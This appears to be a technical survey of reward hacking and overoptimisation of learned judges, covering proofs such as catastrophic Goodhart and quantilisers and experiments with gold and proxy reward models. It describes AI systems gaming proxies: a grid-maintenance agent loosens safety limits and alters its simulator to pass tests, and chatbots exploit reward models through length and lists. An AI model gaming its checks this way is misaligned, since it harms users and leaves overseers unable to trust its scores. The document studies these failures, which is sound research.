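The damage a flawed judge does depends on how large its errors get and where they occur. Under some assumptions about the errors, a system can maximise the score and lose almost nothing, while under others it ends up no better than it started, or far worse. Most of the proofs are short, but it is harder to determine which assumptions fit real judges.

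### A score that is never far wrong

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and U(π) its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any policy at all. Call the policy with the highest score a and the policy with the highest true value b. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than a. Maximising the score therefore loses at most 2ε of true value, however hard the system optimises. If a judge marks out of 10 and is never wrong by more than 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2.

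Small errors add up for an agent that acts over many steps. If the judge can be wrong by 0.01 at each step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the error on a long plan can reach 1 and the loss can reach 2. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) mentions work on robust planning that assumes this kind of limit on the error for every state and action.

The bound requires ε to limit the average error under every policy, but test data only gives the average error over outputs that some existing policy tends to produce. Suppose a judge is exactly right about all but one in a million of the starting policy's answers and overrates the rest by 100 points. Its average error is 0.0001, and a random test set of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of containing a bad case. The policy that maximises the score produces only bad cases, and its KL divergence from the starting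 policy is only 13.8 nats. The judge's average error under that policy is 100, so ε is 100 and the bound is useless.

A high correlation between score and true value has the same weakness. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r wherever a reference policy goes, and work out the worst true reward consistent with that. In places the reference policy never visits, the correlation constrains nothing and the true reward can be arbitrarily low. For a policy that stays within the visited places, they prove that the true reward improves by at least

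r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the gain in proxy reward, both gains are in standard deviations, and χ² is the average squared relative change in how often the policy visits each state and action. Take r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2. If χ² is 8, the policy is sure to gain at least 0.4 in true reward. If it reaches the same proxy gain by moving further, with χ² at 13, the guarantee drops to −0.2, and the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

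### The optimiser's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, they should expect its true value to be lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

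Best-of-n sampling also selects partly for the judge's error. Let each answer's score be U = V + X, where the true value V and the judge's error X are independent standard normals. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 answers averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average. The winner's true value therefore averages about 2.3, compared with 3.24 if the judge made no errors.

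The winner is overrated by 2.3 points, but it is also 2.3 points better than a typical answer. With a million samples, the winner's score averages 6.9 and its true value averages 3.4. The curse alone doesn't produce overoptimisation, because the true value rises even as the gap between it and the score grows.

The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. In the example above, shrinkage halves every score, which corrects the expectation but doesn't change which answer scores highest. It changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. An answer with a score of 3 and an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 1.5, while one with a score of 4 and an error of standard deviation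 3 shrinks to 0.4. To use this against a policy that is exploiting a judge, developers would have to know how unreliable the judge is on the strange answers the policy finds, and they mostly don't know that.

### Errors with heavy tails

The next case differs only in the shape of the error's distribution, which is now heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Most draws are unremarkable, but a few are enormous. An example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where the chance of exceeding a large x falls as 1/x³.

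| | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error: average winning score | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Normal error: average true value | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed error: average winning score | about 14 | about 140 |
| Heavy-tailed error: average true value | about 0.35 | about 0.03 |

Part of the difference is due to this t-distribution also being wider than a standard normal. But with a normal error of the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would still have had a true value of 1.6.

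The shape of the error distribution affects how an answer is likely to reach a high score, such as 20. If value and error are both normal, the most likely split is 10 points of each, because 20 points of error alone would be e^100 times less likely. If the error is heavy-tailed, about one answer in 7,000 has an error above 20, whereas fewer than one in 10^23 has a true value above 10. Almost every answer that scores 20 is then an ordinary answer with a huge error. In this case, as the number of samples grows, the true value of the top-scoring answer rises at first, then falls back towards zero, the average for an unselected answer.

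In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both cases for a system that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of accepted outputs approaches the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of accepted outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises.

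### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail to prevent the bad case, even though it discourages the policy from moving towards rare outputs. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy by making extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose the errors follow the t-distribution above. A policy behaves like the original 99% of the time and spends the other 1% on answers with errors above 1,000, which were originally about one in a billion. This raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, one time in 100,000, the score rises by the same amount but the divergence is only 0.0003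 nats. In general, raising the average by a fixed amount with errors above a threshold t requires giving those answers a share of about 1/t, and the divergence per unit of share grows more slowly than t. The total divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t increases. With a standard normal score, a gain of 15 would require at least 112 nats.

True value gains almost nothing from such small changes. If it has light tails, a policy within 0.0003 nats of the starting policy can hardly differ from it in average true value. The proxy score can then go to infinity while true value stays at the starting level, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

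When the error has light tails and is independent of true value, the penalty does work. Because U = V + X, the optimal policy reweights each output by e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of V, and the policy gains as much true value as it would with a perfect judge and the same β. In the normal example, average true value is 1/β, which keeps growing as the penalty weakens. Half of the KL divergence comes from selecting for error rather than true value.

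The theorem proves that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, score and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, so true value could also rise. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold KL divergence near a target. Their argument, which is only a sketch, is that once the score is large, a policy constrained in this way gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from keeping its ordinary answers good.

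Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur if the score has an upper limit, which developers can easily impose by clipping. The downside of clipping depends on what the score measures. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

### Whether real errors are independent

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. The scores looked normally distributed in every case except Starling on random tokens, which was ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat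 model's texts. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a KL divergence of 13 nats. These results show no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but the search covered a negligible part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out sequences that score much higher.

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimising the score should never reduce true value. But experimenters do see overoptimisation in reward models, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably aren't independent.

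A small example shows how much independence contributes. Let true value be a standard normal. The judge is exactly right about answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, and for the middling answers in between it adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. This judge is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors have light tails. But a score above 6 is about a million times likelier to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an answer that deserves it. However high the score, the winner's expected true value won't rise above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour answers at the top of the noisy band, so it should be 1.)

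If we move the noisy band to answers worth between −2 and −1, the same reasoning gives a winner worth about −1, which is worse than an unselected answer. So a judge with unbiased, light-tailed errors can still cause severe overoptimisation if those errors vary most on bad answers. This seems a more realistic worry than heavy tails, because a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores the strange, bad answers that optimisation produces.

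### Almost every proxy is hackable

The results so far concern how much true value an optimiser loses. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy can meet a stricter standard, under which a higher proxy score never means a lower true value. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, a developer could safely use any training method and stop at any point.

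Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

The first proxy is safe only because the robot has so few policies. Suppose the robot can also randomise its actions. Policy A always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9. A scores higher on the proxy, although B is better.

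Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there times the expected number of visits, so it is linear in the visit counts. Under each reward function, expected reward therefore increases fastest in one fixed direction in the space of visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other, so the proxy is hackable. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because that set also contains every small variation on some policy.

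Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward but an imperfect model of what their actions will cause. Such a model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not prevent this in general. But the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out mistakes above a chosen size.

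Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. Their theorem fairly directly supports the claim that these rewards are hackable, but it doesn't show that optimising them is unsafe. One misranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the two differ in value by a trillionth or training would never reach them. A proxy within ε of the truth everywhere is usually hackable too, but it can misrank only policies whose true values differ by at most 2ε. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem mainly shows that developers can't make a proxy completely safe by leaving out details.

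### Quantilisers

If the proxy can't be made safe, developers can limit how strongly a system optimises it. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation for this purpose, in work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015). A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q by proxy score.

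This rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any cost that is never negative, including one nobody has thought of,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

If one in a million base actions would be disastrous, the 1% quantiliser takes a disastrous action at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if the proxy ranks every disaster at the top. No other rule that meets this limit for every possible cost gets a higher expected proxy score.

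Such a limit prevents the kind of exploit that the KL penalty misses. The policy gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats by making some answers about nine million times as likely. The divergence stayed small because it is an average over outputs. A 1% quantiliser could make those answers at most 100 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of guarantee, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

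The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one base action in 100 is disastrous, the bound for q = 0.01 allows the quantiliser to choose a disastrous action every time. Ordinary human actions may also, through long chains of consequences, do great harm and great good that cancel out on average. A quantiliser might keep most of the harm without the good.

Repetition also weakens the bound. An agent that quantilises two decisions separately, with q = 1/8 each time, can make a harmful pair of actions up to 64 times as likely, compared with at most 8 times if it quantilises the pair as one decision. In one thought experiment, an agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and another computer records the decisions as bits and eventually runs them as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program. Treating the whole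 sequence as one decision restores the bound but leaves the agent much less freedom over each trade.

That caution also means a quantiliser can't reliably find a brilliant plan that the base distribution would produce once in a trillion tries, and such plans are a large part of why people want very capable systems.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove the stronger claim that maximising almost any fixed objective ends in catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. In their model, the true reward gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome can be a whole future history, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. The designer can't state the true reward exactly, so they give the agent a proxy reward that also depends only on outcomes and is fixed before the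 agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the probability of every outcome under every policy, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, contemporary value, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised network would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second, primordial value, is the true reward that results when an agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises an objective unrelated to the true reward. The designer may choose the best such objective, but only without information. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of a random network would rearrange the world into something people probably wouldn't recognise or like.

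Marklund and colleagues assume that primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. This definition can be broad, since a designer who sets the threshold at contemporary value would count anything worse than a useless agent as a catastrophe. Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes create a serious risk of a blackout. Random changes to the code would have been safer, because hardly any would have been accepted.

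The main theorem concerns the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep performance above the threshold. That number is at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

Here T is the threshold and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability B. The attainability, p, is calculated from the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about each outcome in each environment. Averaging these probabilities over the environments the agent might face gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

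With T = 0.5 and B = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with an average probability above one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons, whereas the InstructGPT annotators produced at most 1.2 million.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and the outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so in each group the proxy must usually rank a safe outcome highest. Without information about which outcomes are safe, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability B. Raising that probability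 to T takes about 4 bits per group, and because information about one group doesn't help with another, the total is about 4 billion bits.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The size of the bound comes mostly from attainability, because the bracket grows only with the logarithm of how rare good outcomes are. If one random objective in a trillion produced a perfect outcome and the rest produced outcomes worth zero, B would be about half a millionth and the bracket would still be under 10 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures, with terabytes to specify one safe outcome and millions or billions of outcomes in the contingency plan. B would have to be unimaginably small for the bracket to reach terabytes.

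Attainability is low partly because a complete future history includes details that no agent controls. An agent that keeps the grid running can't also choose the weather for the next ten years. But people mostly don't care about those details, and a proxy that generalised well would ignore them. The theorem's prior excludes such generalisation because it treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good provides no information about an almost identical one.

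Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards. The same formula applies, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p stays tiny in a deterministic environment if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That assumption looks doubtful, because "the grid works and it rains on Tuesday" and "the grid works and it is dry on Tuesday" should have nearly the same reward, yet only one of them is attainable in a given environment. If a capable agent can reach some member of a group half the time, then p is at least 0.5 and the billions of bits in the example shrink to about 8. The theorem then permits a safe proxy that needs few bits, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

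The assumption about the prior also requires that the set of attainable outcomes contain no information about the true reward. In practice, people have shaped much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so the present state of the world is evidence about what they want. A judge built from a language model also starts with a great deal of information about the world and human preferences. This is consistent with a bound on the information needed, since text can supply many bits, but counting only human comparisons greatly underestimates how much information such a judge may have.

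Restricting the objective to outcomes matters just as much. By assumption, some policy chosen without any information already achieves contemporary value. A designer who could reward actions directly would need no information about the true reward, because they could tell the agent to follow that policy. The proxy in the model can't express this instruction because it scores only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues explicitly attribute the danger to objectives over outcomes, in contrast to objectives that evaluate actions, such as imitating people. However, they also claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial training, which seems too broad. A judge that grades a chatbot's reply to one known prompt scores something the chatbot can produce at will, so p is 1 and the bound is a few bits. More information is required when the agent must deal with circumstances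 its designer couldn't foresee.

The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues its objective without further correction. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the proxy would reduce the burden, because the designer could react to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, or that of a model trained for a limited time and then deployed with fixed weights, unless the model behaves as if it were maximising such an objective. The result therefore applies best to a very capable planner with a frozen reward function, acting where its first serious mistake can't be undone. For that system, it gives a reason to worry that doesn't depend on any particular loophole, because patching one adds only a little of the missing information.

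### Limiting capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that do best without any information. It then shifts towards policies with a higher proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty for leaving the starting distribution. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that budget and some level of optimisation pressure will raise expected true value above contemporary value, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

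The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent random noise. Making η small enough keeps the information within any budget. At zero optimisation pressure, true value rises with pressure at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure must help. The noise does not affect it because the noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one.

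The improvement may be tiny. With η = 0.01 and a variance of 0.01, true value initially rises by 0.0001 per unit of pressure. Marklund and colleagues say the result shows that the right limit on capability yields valuable outcomes, but the theorem guarantees only some improvement over a useless agent. It also uses a specially constructed proxy, whereas a learned judge's errors may favour bad policies from the start. Like the quantiliser, the method depends on a harmless starting distribution.

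Together with the catastrophe theorem, this result implies that true value rises from its contemporary level under light optimisation pressure and, if the earlier assumptions hold, eventually falls below the safety threshold. Neither theorem shows where true value peaks or how quickly it falls afterwards. For an actual judge, developers have to find both by measuring true value as they increase the pressure.

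## Experiments that measure true quality while a learned score is optimised

Tracking true quality with human raters soon becomes expensive, because detecting a small difference between two policies takes many comparisons, and plotting one curve may require dozens of policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Many later measurements of overoptimisation use some version of their design.

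### What the design measures

A policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores determine which answer in each pair is labelled better. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy and score its answers with both models throughout, which shows when overoptimisation begins.

Gold scores are cheap and free of human inconsistency, so researchers can vary one factor at a time, such as the size of the proxy. The design also isolates bad extrapolation, because the labels follow the gold model by definition and a gap between the proxy and gold scores means that the proxy failed to learn the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues give the absence of bad labels as their main limitation, since real labels can differ from what people want, for example when labellers choose answers that only look right.

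The results apply to real training only if small reward models err in predicting a large reward model's scores in roughly the same way that reward models err in predicting human preferences.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 90,000 comparisons. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

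best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, and the gold score measured in standard deviations, best-of-16 sampling gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. It would return to zero at a KL divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so with these coefficients best-of-n would waste computing power past the peak but rarely push the gold score below its starting value. Reinforcement learning reaches much larger KL divergences, though it also needs more divergence to produce the same rise or fall in the gold score.

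Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had.

Independent normal noise in the proxy score would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would reward extra length well past the point where it helps.

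Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Since the best-of-n peak is α²/4β, halving β doubles the best possible gain and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

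Two other results are more surprising. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, because it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

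Their reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. If developers retrain the proxy k times during a run, and α and β stay the same, the final gain increases by βd log k. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from retraining, as well as overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

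### What a hundred times more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that developers permit.

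They derive this from a simplified model. Possible answers have independent true values, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, and the policy must choose a suitable one. The developers pick the pairs to compare without knowing the answers' values. Under these assumptions, no policy's average gain can exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

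The proof derives a limit from the KL budget and another from the data. For the KL budget, let Δ be the average gain in true value. The starting policy chooses without information about true values, so the values of its choices follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality in information theory limits how far any average can move when the policy changes: the new average is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of the quantity's exponential. Applying this to t times the gain, for any positive t, gives

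tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest bound, Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This accounts for the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, which is roughly proportional to √KL.

The limit from the data comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so choosing an answer that wasn't compared yields only the average value. The policy therefore can't gain more than it would from the best suitable answer among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of them are suitable. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which gives the data term after a small adjustment for the random number of suitable answers.

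Suppose σ = 1, p = 1 and the KL budget is large. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain from 4.17 to 5.16, or by 24%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, raises it by 16%. Doubling the ceiling from 4.17 would take about 650 trillion comparisons. The proportional improvement is larger when few answers suit each prompt. With p = 0.01, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 2.9 to 4.2, or by 45%.

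More data also justifies slightly more optimisation. The KL budget at which data becomes the limit grows by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, for each hundredfold increase in comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, that corresponds to about 100 times as many samples.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot leaderboard and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, used each proxy for best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts, and recorded its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

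The pattern held with about a third of the labels flipped to imitate noisy annotators. It also held when reweighting the sampled answers by proxy score replaced picking the best one. The main alternative is plain log M, which explained 99.0% in the first test and fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The choice between them matters little for planning, since going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons adds 83% as much as going from 3,000 to 300,000 under the √log M fit, and 100% as much under the log M fit.

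The experiment supports the formula better than the explanation. In the theorem, data is useful only for answers someone has compared. But the test prompts and answers were all new, so any gain came from generalisation, which the model represents only crudely through p. The theorem also doesn't predict overoptimisation. Its proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected true value given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder does no harm on average. Trained proxies fall short of this ideal, and developers still have to find each one's peak by measurement. Aouad and colleagues also only selected from samples of a fixed model, so their test doesn't cover the strange answers a policy may learn to write over thousands of updates.

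### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are pessimistic because disagreement between the models lowers the combined score.

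*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula, −β log(average of e^(−score/β)), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's series expansion gives the rule with the variance. The table applies each rule to three made-up answers.

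| Rule | Scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | Scores all 2.5 | Scores all 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because one proxy gave it a high score, and the pessimistic rules reverse that order. The variance rule overcorrects, giving the first answer a lower score than any of the five proxies did. But if the third answer is bad and all five proxies overrate it, no rule in the table can detect the mistake.

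Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the improvement was about 75%. There was no overoptimisation with the pessimistic rules in either case, but there was with the mean when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

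The extra computation is moderate, since four or five proxies captured most of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces it further by putting three scoring heads on one shared network. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes using a single reward model and subtracting a separate estimate of uncertainty from each score before choosing the best of n answers.

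Results with human preference data are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. On a Reddit summarisation task, they selected summaries by best-of-n sampling and had a larger reward model compare them with the starting policy's summaries. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't. Summaries selected by the last ensemble lost about a third less often than those selected by the single reward model.

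Some exploits earned high scores from every model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid factual errors.

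Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. The members disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training affect the result, but far from the training data they may all extend the same trend. If longer summaries were slightly better in the data, every member may give a very long one a high score, and the ensemble will appear confident where its errors are largest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. Averaging cancels independent errors but leaves any bias the members share.

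### Training against every plausible reward

An alternative is to prepare for errors that no available proxy reveals. Liu and colleagues turn their worst-case calculation for correlated proxies into a training method. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the policy to make its lowest return across them as high as possible. The calculation has an exact solution, so they don't need to train an adversary network, though they still need a network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does.

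They tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on a chatbot whose proxy had 70 million parameters and whose gold model had 8 billion. They mainly compared it with a method from *Correlated Proxies*, which optimises a single proxy and penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The new method had better worst-case returns and similar true returns. On the chatbot task, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true return and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

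The worst-case result is less impressive than it sounds, because only the new method maximises that quantity. The similar true returns suggest that optimising for the worst case lowers true return only slightly, but they don't suggest that it prevents many more actual failures. Part of the advantage also came from better engineering, since the older method's worst-case results improved when Liu and colleagues trained its visit-estimating network for longer.

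Developers would also have to choose r without knowing the truth. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.4 for the chatbot. The method gives no guarantee in situations the reference policy never visits. They excluded trajectories through such situations from the worst-case returns and reported their frequency separately. Strong optimisation tends to lead to these situations, so that frequency may matter more than the worst-case returns.

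### Blind spots shared with the gold model

The main objection to the gold-model design is that the gold model is itself a learned judge. An example from Gao and colleagues, which they use for another purpose, shows the problem. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small proxy to select among its answers. The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

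One riddle is little evidence about averages, but the experiment's design cannot reveal such errors in the gold model. The proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so a proxy that copies one of its mistakes is scored as more accurate, and more data reinforces the mistake. If people scored the same answers, the curve of Aouad and colleagues might level off earlier than it does with the gold scores.

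Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this effect using two evaluators: a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and a general language model not trained on that data. Both rated ensembles above single reward models. But the general model's ratings showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. An evaluator trained on the same data as the proxy is therefore likely to understate reward hacking.

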